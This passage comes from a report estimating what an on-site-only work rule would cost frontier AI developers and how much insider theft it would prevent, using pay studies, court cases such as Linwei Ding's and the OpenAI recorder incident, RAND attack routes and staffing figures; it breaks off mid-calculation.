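Cleared workers in SCIFs might seem to offer direct evidence of what employers pay for presence. But a cleared engineer's salary also reflects the scarcity of clearances and the burden of a day without her phone. To separate the payments, one would need at least three groups with the same occupation and experience. The figures here are invented to show the method:

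| Engineer | Pay |
|---|---|
| No clearance, some home days | $150,000 |
| Clearance, some home days | $165,000 |
| Clearance, all work in a SCIF | $175,000 |

The difference between the first two rows is the clearance premium, $15,000, and the difference between the last two is the premium for working on site without a phone, $10,000. Comparing only the first and last rows would put that second premium at $25,000, two and a half times the correct figure. Comparing the last two rows is feasible in principle, since many contractors now offer hybrid work to some of their cleared staff.

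INSA's proposed 25% bonus for SCIF work is only a recommendation, so it does not show how much extra pay workers need to accept that work. Federal salaries are an even worse guide, because shared pay scales left the Defense Intelligence Agency little room to offer its contracting officers a premium.

An AI developer would not have to pay the clearance premium, because other employers would not value its internal vetting. It should therefore estimate its costs from the figures for technology workers rather than from the salaries of defense contractors.

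### The premium for one engineer

Consider an engineer with total pay of $250,000 who works at home two days a week and would lose both days. The studies mostly measure the pay cut she would accept to have home days, and the raise that would make up for losing them is a larger percentage:

raise = cut ÷ (1 − cut).

| Basis for the estimate | Pay cut she would accept | Raise she would need | Dollars a year |
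|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in 27 countries | 5% | 5.3% | $13,000 |
| Mas and Pallais's applicants | 8% | 8.7% | $22,000 |
| IT workers earning over $150,000, survey | 15.8% | 18.8% | $47,000 |
| Cullen and colleagues' job offers | 25.6% | 34.4% | $86,000 |

A low estimate is therefore about $13,000 and a high one about $86,000. The high one is hard to believe. With 46 working weeks a year she has 92 home days, so $86,000 comes to about $935 for each, and she earns about $1,090 per working day. Some people would want nearly a second day's pay for each home day they gave up, but that seems unlikely to be typical. A raise of 5 to 19%, or $13,000 to $47,000, is a more reasonable range for an engineer like her.

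The company's total cost also depends on whether it pays everyone the same. If it gives the whole team the raise that its most reluctant member needs, most of the money goes to people who would have accepted less. It could save money by negotiating retention awards individually. Cullen and colleagues found that pay at technology companies already varies a good deal among people in the same job, so individual awards would not be unusual, though staff who agreed early might resent them.

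### How far the figures apply to AI researchers

Researchers at frontier AI developers earn far more than the people in any of these studies, and it is unclear how the value of home days changes with pay. If it is a fixed sum, because it consists mostly of things like childcare, it becomes a small share of a high salary. If it is mostly time, it rises with pay. Two home days that each save an hour of commuting are worth

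2 hours ÷ 40 hours = 5% of pay

to someone who values an hour of her time at what she earns in it. The surveys suggest that the share may even increase with pay, but their high earners were people on $150,000 or somewhat more.

For a researcher on an assumed $1 million a year, the fixed sum from Mas and Pallais's average would be $22,000, or about 2%. The 18.8% raise that matches the answers of well-paid IT workers would be $188,000. A researcher who turned it down would give up about $2,000, or half a day's pay, for each day worked at home.

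The average worker's valuation of working from home may overstate that of AI researchers. People who care a lot about working from home have had little reason to join an employer that expects them to come in, so those who did join probably resemble the people in Mas and Pallais's panel who had no home-working arrangement. Many AI researchers also want to work on the most advanced systems with particular colleagues, and would put up with a lot to do so.

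None of these studies estimates how much workers value the option to work at home in the evening. The nearest evidence is from Mas and Pallais, who found that call-centre applicants wanted 14% more pay to work from noon to eight, and 19% more for a schedule that included weekends. Those applicants wanted a nine-to-five job, so these figures should not be added to the premium for researchers who already choose to work late.

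A researcher who now works at home two days a week would plausibly need a premium of 2 to 19% of pay to work only on site, with a best guess of about 5%. This guess is a judgement based on the value of the commuting time and the likelihood that people who strongly prefer working from home went elsewhere. The premium should be about half as large for someone who would lose one home day, and close to zero for someone who already comes in five days a week, apart from compensation for the lost evenings. The upper half of the range becomes more likely if a competitor offers home days with similar pay and equally interesting work. A developer that pays a smaller premium than its staff need should expect some of the added departures estimated earlier.

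## Whether working on site reduces theft and spying

How much theft an on-site-only rule prevents depends on how the thief gets access. The rule closes routes that run through a home or a hotel room, but it does much less to stop theft by people who are allowed in the building.

### What the rule keeps out

Working at home gives attackers opportunities that disappear when the work stays in an approved building. A burglar can take a laptop, a visitor can read a screen, and a neighbour can overhear calls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues link three of the attack routes in their RAND catalogue to dispersed work: onlookers, access to devices outside the office, and the removal of devices and storage media.

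The rule can also make a stolen password useless. If protected systems accept connections only from inside the building, a thief abroad who tricks an engineer into revealing her password cannot log in with it. The company has to build this limit into its network, because a written policy alone would not stop the thief.

By a generous count, an on-site-only rule hinders about a dozen of the 44 routes in the catalogue. The rest are much the same wherever engineers work. They include unpatched software, badly configured servers, tampered open-source components and bribery.

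The experts RAND consulted judged some routes more dangerous than others, which a count does not show. They judged whether each of five classes of attacker could feasibly use each route, and RAND converted their yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. The experts rated human intelligence threats, meaning attacks that work through people, as highly feasible for all five classes, and gave similar ratings to weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures. Even the weakest class, roughly one person with some professional knowledge, a few days and up to $1,000, could plausibly exploit an exposed password, a misconfigured system or a talkative former employee.

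RAND lists seven human intelligence routes: bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, pressure on the organisation, former employees, and drawing information out of people in conversation. An on-site-only rule does little to prevent six of them, and it makes planting a candidate harder only if the candidate cannot or will not turn up in person.

These ratings are opinions about what is feasible, not measurements of how often each kind of attack happens. Most of the experts worked in security and may take such threats more seriously than an average manager would. Still, the cases that have reached the courts mostly fit the ratings.

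### Hires who never appear

An on-site-only rule works best against people who get remote jobs under false names. For several years, North Korea has placed technology workers in remote jobs at Western companies, mainly to earn money for the state. According to US prosecutors, the workers apply using the identities of real Americans, and accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them connected. In July 2025, a court sentenced an accomplice in Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 US companies.

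Some of these workers have taken data in addition to collecting wages. In June 2025, the Justice Department said that one had accessed export-controlled files at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Frontier AI developers are also targets. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its 2026 share listing that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Most risk statements describe what might happen, but this one reports attempts that had already taken place. The difference matters because companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, and nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic did not say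 in the statement whether any of the applicants got a job.

A worker in Pyongyang or Shenyang could not do a job that requires daily attendance in San Francisco, so the rule would stop nearly all of these hires. Requiring every recruit to collect her laptop in person and show her identity documents would be cheaper and would stop many of them, because an impostor abroad would need a convincing stand-in.

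One visit would not catch an employee who uses his real identity but lets someone else do his job. A Maryland man pleaded guilty in 2025 after taking remote software jobs in his own name and letting someone in China do the work. He could have passed any identity check. Requiring him to work in the office every day would have ended the arrangement, and regular in-person meetings at which colleagues asked him about his code probably would have too.

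An on-site-only rule also improves the chances of punishing a thief. Prosecutors have mostly caught the accomplices in the North Korean schemes, because the workers themselves are out of reach. Someone who has to enter a building in California every day can be arrested there, which may deter some people who would take the risk from abroad.

### Two thousand pages from Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee involved both remote and on-site access. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The material covered the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During the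 same period, he was dealing with one Chinese start-up and founding another.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the zero to six months the guidelines suggested, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over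 US AI trade-secret theft*.

An on-site-only rule would probably not have stopped Ding. He had legitimate access to the files and sent them out over the internet, which he could have done as easily from the office as from home. Cutting the internal network off from the internet would have stopped the uploads, and software that blocks transfers to personal accounts might have too. Either measure can work without an on-site-only rule, though a network is easier to isolate if it exists in only a few buildings.

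Ding was also absent without Google's attendance records showing it. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge several times to make it seem he was working in his office, prosecutors said, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A badge reader cannot identify the person carrying the badge. A guard who checks faces would be harder to fool, as would a colleague required to be present under two-person integrity.

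The amount Ding took matters for judging the rule, because nobody can memorise two thousand pages of technical documents. If a developer kept its files in approved rooms on an isolated network and stopped people from carrying out papers and devices, a thief would have to rely on memory and notes. That would do much to protect a complicated training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, but little to protect an insight that takes three sentences to explain.

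Three engineers at other technology companies face similar accusations. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces their indictment for allegedly conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other firms.

### A recorder in a meeting room at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI's leaders held meetings and briefed government officials there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The company fired him the same day.

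Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. Most of what follows is the prosecution's account. He had no authority to enter the room, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near it about six times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera until the company found the recorder and installed one. On 5 October, the new camera filmed him looking behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room, as Lacsina reports in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

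A court filing of 23 November made the allegations more serious. Investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). That suggests he had been recording for weeks before 28 September, when investigators think he installed the recorder. The filing also says he uploaded some of the files to Dropbox and often communicated with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the same period. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) adds that investigators found pictures of a confidential partnership document on his phone.

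The evidence that the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters was spying is weak so far. The October indictment does not accuse him of espionage or stealing trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). In November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had done either or had acted for a foreign government, but a week later one of them told the court that his computer contained trade-secret material. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

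If the allegations are true, an on-site-only rule would not have prevented the recordings, because the engineer made them at the office. Meeting in person would also have made his spying easier, because leaders who hold sensitive discussions in the same room every week give an eavesdropper one place to bug. To record the same people on a video call, he would have had to compromise someone's home or laptop.

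Measures that usually come with the rule, such as a device ban and two-person integrity, might have stopped him. But OpenAI could have locked the room, put a camera in it and searched it regularly for a small fraction of the cost of moving all sensitive work on site.

OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Apart from the photographed document, prosecutors have described mostly recorded speech. RAND's experts also feared that algorithmic insights would leak through conversation.

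### Snowden and Teixeira

Government secure sites have required on-site work for decades, so their history is evidence of how insiders behave under that rule. In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied a large number of classified files and gave them to journalists. He had a top-secret clearance and worked in a secured government building, and his job in computer administration gave him broad access. The agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators in response.

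Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, did technical support at a base on Cape Cod. In 2022 and 2023, he shared classified documents in an online chat group, first by typing out their contents and later by taking papers home and photographing them. He had a clearance and worked inside an approved facility. The rules forbade him to take anything home, but nobody stopped him when he left with the papers. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

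Working near other people is supposed to help catch insiders, because colleagues notice odd behaviour. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit knew of several occasions on which he had sought out or written down intelligence he did not need, but that some of them had failed to report the full extent of it. Colleagues have fewer chances to notice such behaviour when a researcher works at home, but the extra chances on site help little if nobody reports what they see.

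The two cases show that an on-site-only rule, even with vetting and a ban on personal devices, is not enough to stop a determined insider. They do not show that secure sites are more prone to theft than homes. Classified work of this kind was hardly ever done at home, so nearly every theft of classified material had to start at a secure site. The cases also leave out any thefts the rule prevented, such as a laptop being stolen from an employee's car.

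### Why there is no reliable rate

A better test would compare theft rates among remote and office staff doing similar work. No source without a commercial interest seems to have published such figures. Companies that sell monitoring software publish surveys in which managers blame remote work for insider incidents, but the respondents are mostly giving opinions, and the companies benefit if customers are worried.

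Serious theft is also too rare for a single company to measure. Suppose that hybrid staff commit one serious theft for every 5,000 people per year, and that on-site-only work halves that rate. A study would need about 24 thefts in the hybrid group and 12 in the other before the difference was twice as large as its random variation:

(24 − 12) ÷ √(24 + 12) = 2.

At the assumed rate, that means following 120,000 people in each group for a year, or 12,000 for ten years. Even then, the study would count only discovered thefts. Copying files from home over a company connection usually leaves a record, while remembering a conversation leaves none, so the comparison could make remote work look worse than it is.

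The pandemic moved many people home at once and might have supplied some evidence. In *Assessing Security Risk in a New Normal*, a RAND study, Yeung, Zelazny and colleagues (2023) examined how it affected the behaviour that US officials consider when they decide whom to trust with secrets. They identified relevant factors from vetting documents, including money trouble, alcohol, drugs, mental health and the increase in remote work, then searched the literature and interviewed specialists. During the pandemic, people drank more, lost jobs and income, and had more mental health problems, and these problems affected some groups more than others.

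Yeung and colleagues examined whether investigators would judge applicants fairly after a period like the pandemic, so they did not compare thefts by remote and on-site staff. Their findings are still relevant because a foreign intelligence service can exploit money trouble and distress, including among the cleared contractors left idle in 2020. They recommend that officials find out whether the pandemic caused the changes in behaviour, and the same caution applies to blaming remote work for them.

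### How the rule could add to the danger

Having everyone work at one site makes it a more valuable target. A bug, a dishonest cleaner or a compromised door system at the only approved building could expose the whole research programme, while a break-in at one researcher's flat exposes only her part of it. A foreign intelligence service could also identify the people with access by watching who goes in each morning. Employees can still be reached outside the office. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at the data company Palantir.

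A well-known site may attract violence too. According to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a man travelled from Texas to San Francisco in April 2026 to kill the chief executive of an AI company, threw a firebomb at a residence and tried to set a related business on fire. A secure building would protect staff from such an attack better than an ordinary office, but it would also put more of them in one place.

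Resentment could also lead some employees to steal. RAND places disgruntled employees in the same class of attacker as criminal syndicates. An on-site-only rule takes away remote work, which many staff value, and the angriest employee may still have access to everything. No study shows that such rules lead to theft, and most people who dislike a policy complain or resign. There is also some evidence that on-site work could reduce resentment, because earlier research found that remote staff became less committed to their employers.

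Resignations probably matter more than revenge. The estimate from return-to-office mandates was about 3 extra departures a year per 100 senior technical staff, or about 6 a year in a group of 200. Those people would take the company's insights with them, most of them presumably to competitors. RAND's experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees.

The rule reduces total losses only if

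thefts prevented per year × harm per theft > added departures per year × harm per departure.

If an on-site-only rule prevents one serious theft every ten years and causes six extra departures a year, the average departure must do less than a sixtieth of the harm of a theft for the rule to be worthwhile (0.1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.017). That is easy to believe for a government worried about a hostile state, because a researcher who moves between two well-guarded American companies has given the state nothing. It is much less certain for the company, because the researcher may take years of know-how to its closest rival.

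### Protection that lets people work at home

Several cheaper measures are meant to prevent the same thefts. The company can allow access only from managed devices, which are computers it owns, updates and can erase remotely. It can keep all protected files on its own servers, so that a laptop at home can display but not store them. Staff can log in with a physical key they plug into the laptop, which makes a stolen password useless alone. Recruits can prove their identity in person on the first day and again at regular team meetings.

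The table compares these measures, taken together, with an on-site-only rule that has no device ban or isolated network. The entries are judgements.

| Threat | On-site-only rule alone | Remote work with the cheaper measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thief steals a laptop from a home or car | Stops it, if laptops stay in the building | Thief gets a locked machine with no protected files |
| Outsider uses a stolen password | Stops it, if systems reject outside connections | Mostly stops it |
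| Impostor abroad gets a remote job | Stops it | Mostly stops it |
| Employee lends his job to someone else | Stops it | Regular meetings in person may reveal it |
| Visitor reads or photographs the screen at home | Stops it | Does little |
| Hacker takes control of the laptop while it is in use | Makes it somewhat harder | Hacker sees what the user sees |
| Employee uploads files to a private account | Does little | Mostly stops it, if the company also blocks such uploads |
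| Employee bugs a meeting room | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Employee passes on what she remembers | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The cheaper measures do nearly as well as on-site-only work against the threats in the first three rows, and better against an employee who does what Ding did. If the equipment, software and travel cost $5,000 a year per researcher, an assumed figure, that would be less than half the $12,500 cost of a 5% pay premium for an engineer earning $250,000. The cheaper measures would also drive fewer people away.

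The cheaper measures are weakest when an attacker can get into the home or take over the laptop. A criminal gang will seldom plant a camera in a researcher's study, but an intelligence service with a hundred people, a year and $10 million might. RAND's fourth security level is meant to stop roughly that kind of attacker. An on-site-only rule therefore adds little to the cheaper measures for a developer that worries mainly about criminals and impostors, but it adds more for one that expects to be a state's target.

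Wherever its staff work, a developer can limit each person to the secrets their job requires. It can also limit what AI coding assistants can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal protected work to people who are not allowed to see it. According to Constantin, Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Such monitoring could also cause resentment, though it would not stop anyone from working at home.

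A company could also replace some of the guesswork with a trial. Real thefts are too rare to compare, but a company can hire testers to simulate many of them. The testers could try to get a harmless marked file from researchers working at home under the cheaper measures, and from the same researchers in the office, with the researchers' consent to any test that involved their homes. A hundred attempts in each setting would show whether the home days were the weak point. The testers would have to try bribery and friendly conversation as well as hacking, or the office would look safer than it is.

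## How AI developers already work in person

An on-site-only rule costs a company less if its staff already come in every day. The table lists the 2026 attendance rules at six frontier AI developers, as far as job postings and press reports disclose them.

| Developer | Attendance rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three days a week | Its own job postings, August and November 2026 |
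| Anthropic | At least 25% of the time, more for some roles | Its own job posting, January 2026, and a repost from July 2026 |
| Microsoft AI | Four days a week for staff who live near an office | Press reports, September and November 2025 |
| xAI | Jobs marked as on-site | Job boards, February to June 2026 |
| Meta's superintelligence group | Not established here; most of Meta had a three-day rule | Press reports, December 2025 |
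| Google DeepMind | Not established here | |

OpenAI's office attendance rule applies to people who work close to its secrets. Its *Research Program Manager* listing is for a job embedded in the teams that train its models, based in San Francisco with three office days a week. In August OpenAI offered research engineers and scientists the same terms.

Anthropic told applicants in January that it expected all staff to be in one of its offices at least a quarter of the time, or about five working days a month. *Standards Editor*, an Anthropic posting that a job board copied in July, has the same wording. Anthropic has also told applicants that most staff live in the San Francisco Bay Area and come in regularly, and that some live further away and come in for one week a month. Its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists commuter benefits and home office stipends.

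Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman that builds the Copilot assistant, requires four office days a week, while most other Microsoft staff have to come in three days. The CFO's *Microsoft mandates office return* cites an internal document that sets this rule from 26 January 2026 for people who live within 50 miles of a major US hub, or within 25 miles of the division's offices abroad. Shibu's *Microsoft’s AI CEO Has a Strict In-Person Work Policy* (2025) reports that Suleyman already required four days in November 2025, so the document may have formalised existing practice. Executives who report directly to him must approve any exception.

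Suleyman's stated reason for in-person work is collaboration rather than secrecy. He likes open floors with "neighborhoods" of 20 to 30 people, where everyone can see who is in. People on an open floor can also see each other's screens and overhear each other's calls, so a secure version would need walls around each neighborhood. But a group that size would have little trouble maintaining two-person integrity during the day.

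xAI seems to be the closest of the six to full on-site work. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), for people who work on the first and largest stage of training, and xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Interpretability* (2026), for people who study how models work internally, are both for on-site jobs in Palo Alto. xAI's *Technical Recruiter* is also for an in-person role, so the practice extends beyond researchers.

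The evidence for xAI is weaker than for OpenAI and Anthropic because it comes from job boards. One lists xAI with 30 employees and a founding date of 2014, details that apparently belong to another company. Another, refresh.cv, labels the company "Hybrid" but marks the jobs at the top of its list as on-site. An on-site label also doesn't show whether a manager would let someone work from home occasionally.

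Attendance rules also don't reliably show how often people come in. Engineers at the American online retailer came in 1.9 days a week when the company asked for three. AI researchers may well come in more than their employers require, since many want to be near their colleagues, but outsiders can't tell without badge records.

### Rooms that other staff cannot enter

Some AI developers have already built part of the physical separation that an on-site-only rule would need. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and discuss them in shared spaces. The company also installed fingerprint scanners at its offices and used computers that never connect to the internet, according to McKay's summary of the report, *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

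SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. DeepSeek had allegedly trained it on data from ChatGPT. Anyone with an account can collect ChatGPT's answers, so requiring OpenAI's staff to work on-site would not have prevented this.

A second Financial Times report, in November 2026, described "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI. Constantin recounts that the company also puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's superintelligence group has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

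A turnstile controls who enters a room, but someone with the right access may still be able to open the same project at home. Staff can use OpenAI's offline computers only on site, so whatever the company keeps on them is already subject to an on-site-only rule in practice. It is unclear how much of its research that includes.

The tents may have protected only a small share of OpenAI's secrets. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. On their account, an engineer could have read at home some of what the tents were meant to hide. Some of these complaints date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they may not describe the current system.

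In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of NDTV's sources. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, doubts that AI companies will accept much delay for security, and wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If code access is still that broad, an on-site-only rule would cover nearly every OpenAI engineer unless the company first separated its protected code from the rest.

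OpenAI has also begun giving outsiders access under stricter conditions. In November it announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "a secure, on-site environment" among the protocols. Preparing such a space for a few visitors gives OpenAI some practice in running one, though a space for hundreds of researchers would be a much larger project.

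### Offices in several cities

Staff who live far from the main office have the most to lose from an on-site-only rule, and Anthropic seems to have many of them. At the start of 2026, more than 1,300 of its 2,500 employees were in the Bay Area (The Real Deal, *Anthropic leases more office space in San Francisco*, 2026), which leaves up to 48% elsewhere. By 30 September it had 5,300 employees (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). If the proportion stayed the same, up to about 2,500 people now work outside the Bay Area.

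Many of them probably never touch protected material. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open roles in early March. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, and 48% of its sales openings were outside the United States. Sales jobs abroad were therefore about

0.31 × 0.48 ≈ 15%

of everything it advertised. Someone who sells Claude in Tokyo needs to know the product but not how Anthropic trained it.

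Research accounted for only 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's. These shares understate how many people the rule would cover, because jobs writing training code may be listed under engineering rather than research. The mix of openings can also differ a good deal from the mix of existing staff.

Anthropic's new offices could give some of its distant staff a secure room nearby. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, more than 50 employees have been working from a WeWork shared office, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease*. Bringing a few rented rooms there up to the standard of a SCIF would be hard. The company has now leased 24,000 square feet nearby, enough for 120 desks, and could build a secure room before people move in. It has also leased 113,000 square feet in Seattle, according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic signs 113,000-square-foot lease in Seattle's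 South Lake Union*.

Offices in other cities do not help an engineer who lives far from all of them. They also help little if only one or two people at an office do protected work, because two-person integrity requires two authorized people to be present. xAI may have this problem too, because SpaceX's *Member of Technical Staff*, a model-training job on xAI's job list, lists Palo Alto, Austin, New York and Seattle as locations. Microsoft AI has offices in China, where a secure room would be hard to reconcile with the travel limits in RAND's level 5.

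Even within one region, staff are spread over several buildings. Anthropic has leased space in a row of buildings on Howard Street in San Francisco, including a short-term lease for another 350 desks, according to CoStar. It plans to move its headquarters into a 25-storey tower on the same street in 2027. OpenAI has leased five buildings in Mountain View, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Leases 5-Building Mountain View Office Campus*. They are roughly 35 miles from its San Francisco offices. If OpenAI's secure rooms were only in San Francisco, a researcher based in Mountain View could come to the office five days a week and still be unable to do protected work there.

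### Evenings, nights and trips

Attendance rules set how many days people come in, but not what they do after they go home. This report does not establish how many hours staff at these companies work. xAI has advertised for recruiters who "operate with intensity", but such wording is weak evidence about hours.

The reason to work in the evening is stronger in AI research than in most office jobs, because experiments run for hours or days without anyone present. Suppose that a researcher starts one at six in the evening and it crashes at eight. If she checks from home at nine, she can fix the error and restart, having lost an hour. Under an on-site-only rule she finds out at nine the next morning and has lost 13. If this happened on one working day in ten, over 230 working days, the extra delay would come to

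23 × 12 = 276 hours,

or more than 11 days a year. The chips could run other jobs in the meantime, so most of the loss is time spent waiting for results. She could drive back to the office, but few people would make an hour's round trip for a five-minute fix, and under two-person integrity a colleague would have to come too. Software that detects common errors and restarts the job would save some of this time.

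Large training runs use thousands of chips for weeks, and when some of the chips fail, the whole run can stall until someone steps in. Companies that run computer systems around the clock usually have an engineer on call, who gets an alert on her phone and logs in from home. If the systems were on an isolated network, she couldn't log in from home, and she would get alerts only if the company built a way for them to leave the network.

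The alternative is a night shift. If the secure room is normally staffed for 50 hours a week, it is empty for the other 118, and two people at all times would add

118 × 2 ÷ 40 ≈ 6

full-time engineers, or about seven once holidays are covered. They might not know how to fix a fault in somebody else's code, and at RAND's level 5 they could not ring the person who does. A secure room in Europe could cover part of the Californian night during its own working day, if the company were willing to hold the same secrets there.

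OpenAI's job postings list several company-wide office closures a year in addition to public holidays. Training runs can continue through a holiday or closure if someone watches them remotely, but under an on-site-only rule some people would have to come in.

A researcher at a week-long conference would also be unable to look at her own results or review a colleague's code, though she could still read email that contains nothing protected. The loss would probably be largest for senior people, who travel more and whose teams wait for their decisions. In March, 11% of openings at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI were technical jobs helping customers adopt AI. People in those jobs presumably travel often, so the companies would do well to keep protected material out of their work.

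Companies may cut some conference travel anyway. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that some technology companies had discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences, for fear that spies would seduce them. A company that did this would lose less from an on-site-only rule.

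### What the rule would still take away

The table compares a researcher who already comes in four or five days a week with one who lives far from any office and visits for one week a month. It assumes that all their work is protected.

| Now possible | Comes in four or five days a week | Lives far from any office |
|---|---|---|
| Work during normal hours | Continues, but any home day moves to the office | Stops for three weeks in four |
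| Evening and weekend work at home | Stops | Stops |
| Answering night alerts | Needs a shift on site | Stops |
| Work while travelling | Stops | Stops |
| Choice of where to live | Within reach of a secure site, as now | Must move, change jobs within the company or leave |

The evening loss depends on how much work people now do at home. If the first researcher worked as much outside the normal day as HCL's staff did, she would lose about 5% of her hours by giving up a quarter of that work, or 21% by giving up all of it. She could lose up to another 4% from two weeks of travel in a 46-week working year. She would make up some of these hours by staying later at the office.

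If a team of 20 included two people like the second researcher, each of them would lose 75% of their protected work unless they moved or changed roles. Together they would lose the equivalent of 1.5 full-time jobs. The other 18 would lose about 9% each, from evenings and trips, or 1.6 jobs in total. The two distant colleagues would therefore account for about half of the team's lost work.

In such a team, most of the loss falls outside the ordinary working day of people who live nearby. That probably describes xAI, and the staff at Microsoft AI who live close enough to fall under its four-day rule. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic only if people there come in more often than their employers ask. An OpenAI researcher who works from home on both permitted days would still do her daytime work under an on-site-only rule, but she would lose those two days at home each week, and the company would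 face most of the pay premium and departures estimated for that change. A nearby Anthropic researcher who came in only a quarter of the time would lose nearly four days a week at home.

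## An estimate of the cost for an AI developer

Nobody appears to have published a figure for what an on-site-only rule would cost a frontier AI developer. The estimate below is original arithmetic that combines the ranges already established for pay, departures, lost time and output with some assumptions. The yearly cost is

N × s × [Q + Y × (h + f − g)].

N is the number of technical staff, and s is the share the rule covers. The terms in brackets are for one covered person over one year. Q is the cost of keeping or replacing her, and Y is the value of her output. The other letters are shares of Y. She loses h because she can't do some work off site, loses f to lockers, doors and device rules, and gains g from sitting with her colleagues.

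The share s is a fraction of people, not hours. Someone who needs protected files only occasionally may still have to come in most days, so she counts as fully covered.

The example company starts out requiring three office days a week, as OpenAI's job postings do. Its staff would therefore lose two home days a week, the change that the earlier ranges for pay and departures cover.

### Staff numbers and pay

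Technical staff made up 56% of Anthropic's workforce in 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so about 3,000 were technical staff. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in total early in the year, and *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reports that it intended to hire nearly as many more. The examples use 1,000 technical staff because that number is easy to scale. The results for Anthropic would be about three times as large.

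These companies pay far more than the employers in any study of home working. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The figure comes from financial data that investors saw and the Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

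Anthropic seems to be in the same range. Its listing documents show $23.7 billion of expense for restricted stock that it has yet to record, over an average of about 2.1 years, according to IBTimes UK. Spread evenly over the whole workforce, that comes to

$23.7 billion ÷ 2.1 ÷ 5,300 ≈ $2.1 million per person per year.

The real distribution is surely uneven, and these are accounting expenses, not cash. The estimate uses $1.5 million as the total pay of one technical employee. This figure leaves out salary, but it includes share awards that might be worth less than the accounts assume.

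### What a year of someone's work is worth

The lowest reasonable value for Y is what the company pays, $1.5 million. For higher values, revenue per employee is a rough guide. OpenAI's stock compensation equals 46.2% of its revenue, so its revenue per employee was about

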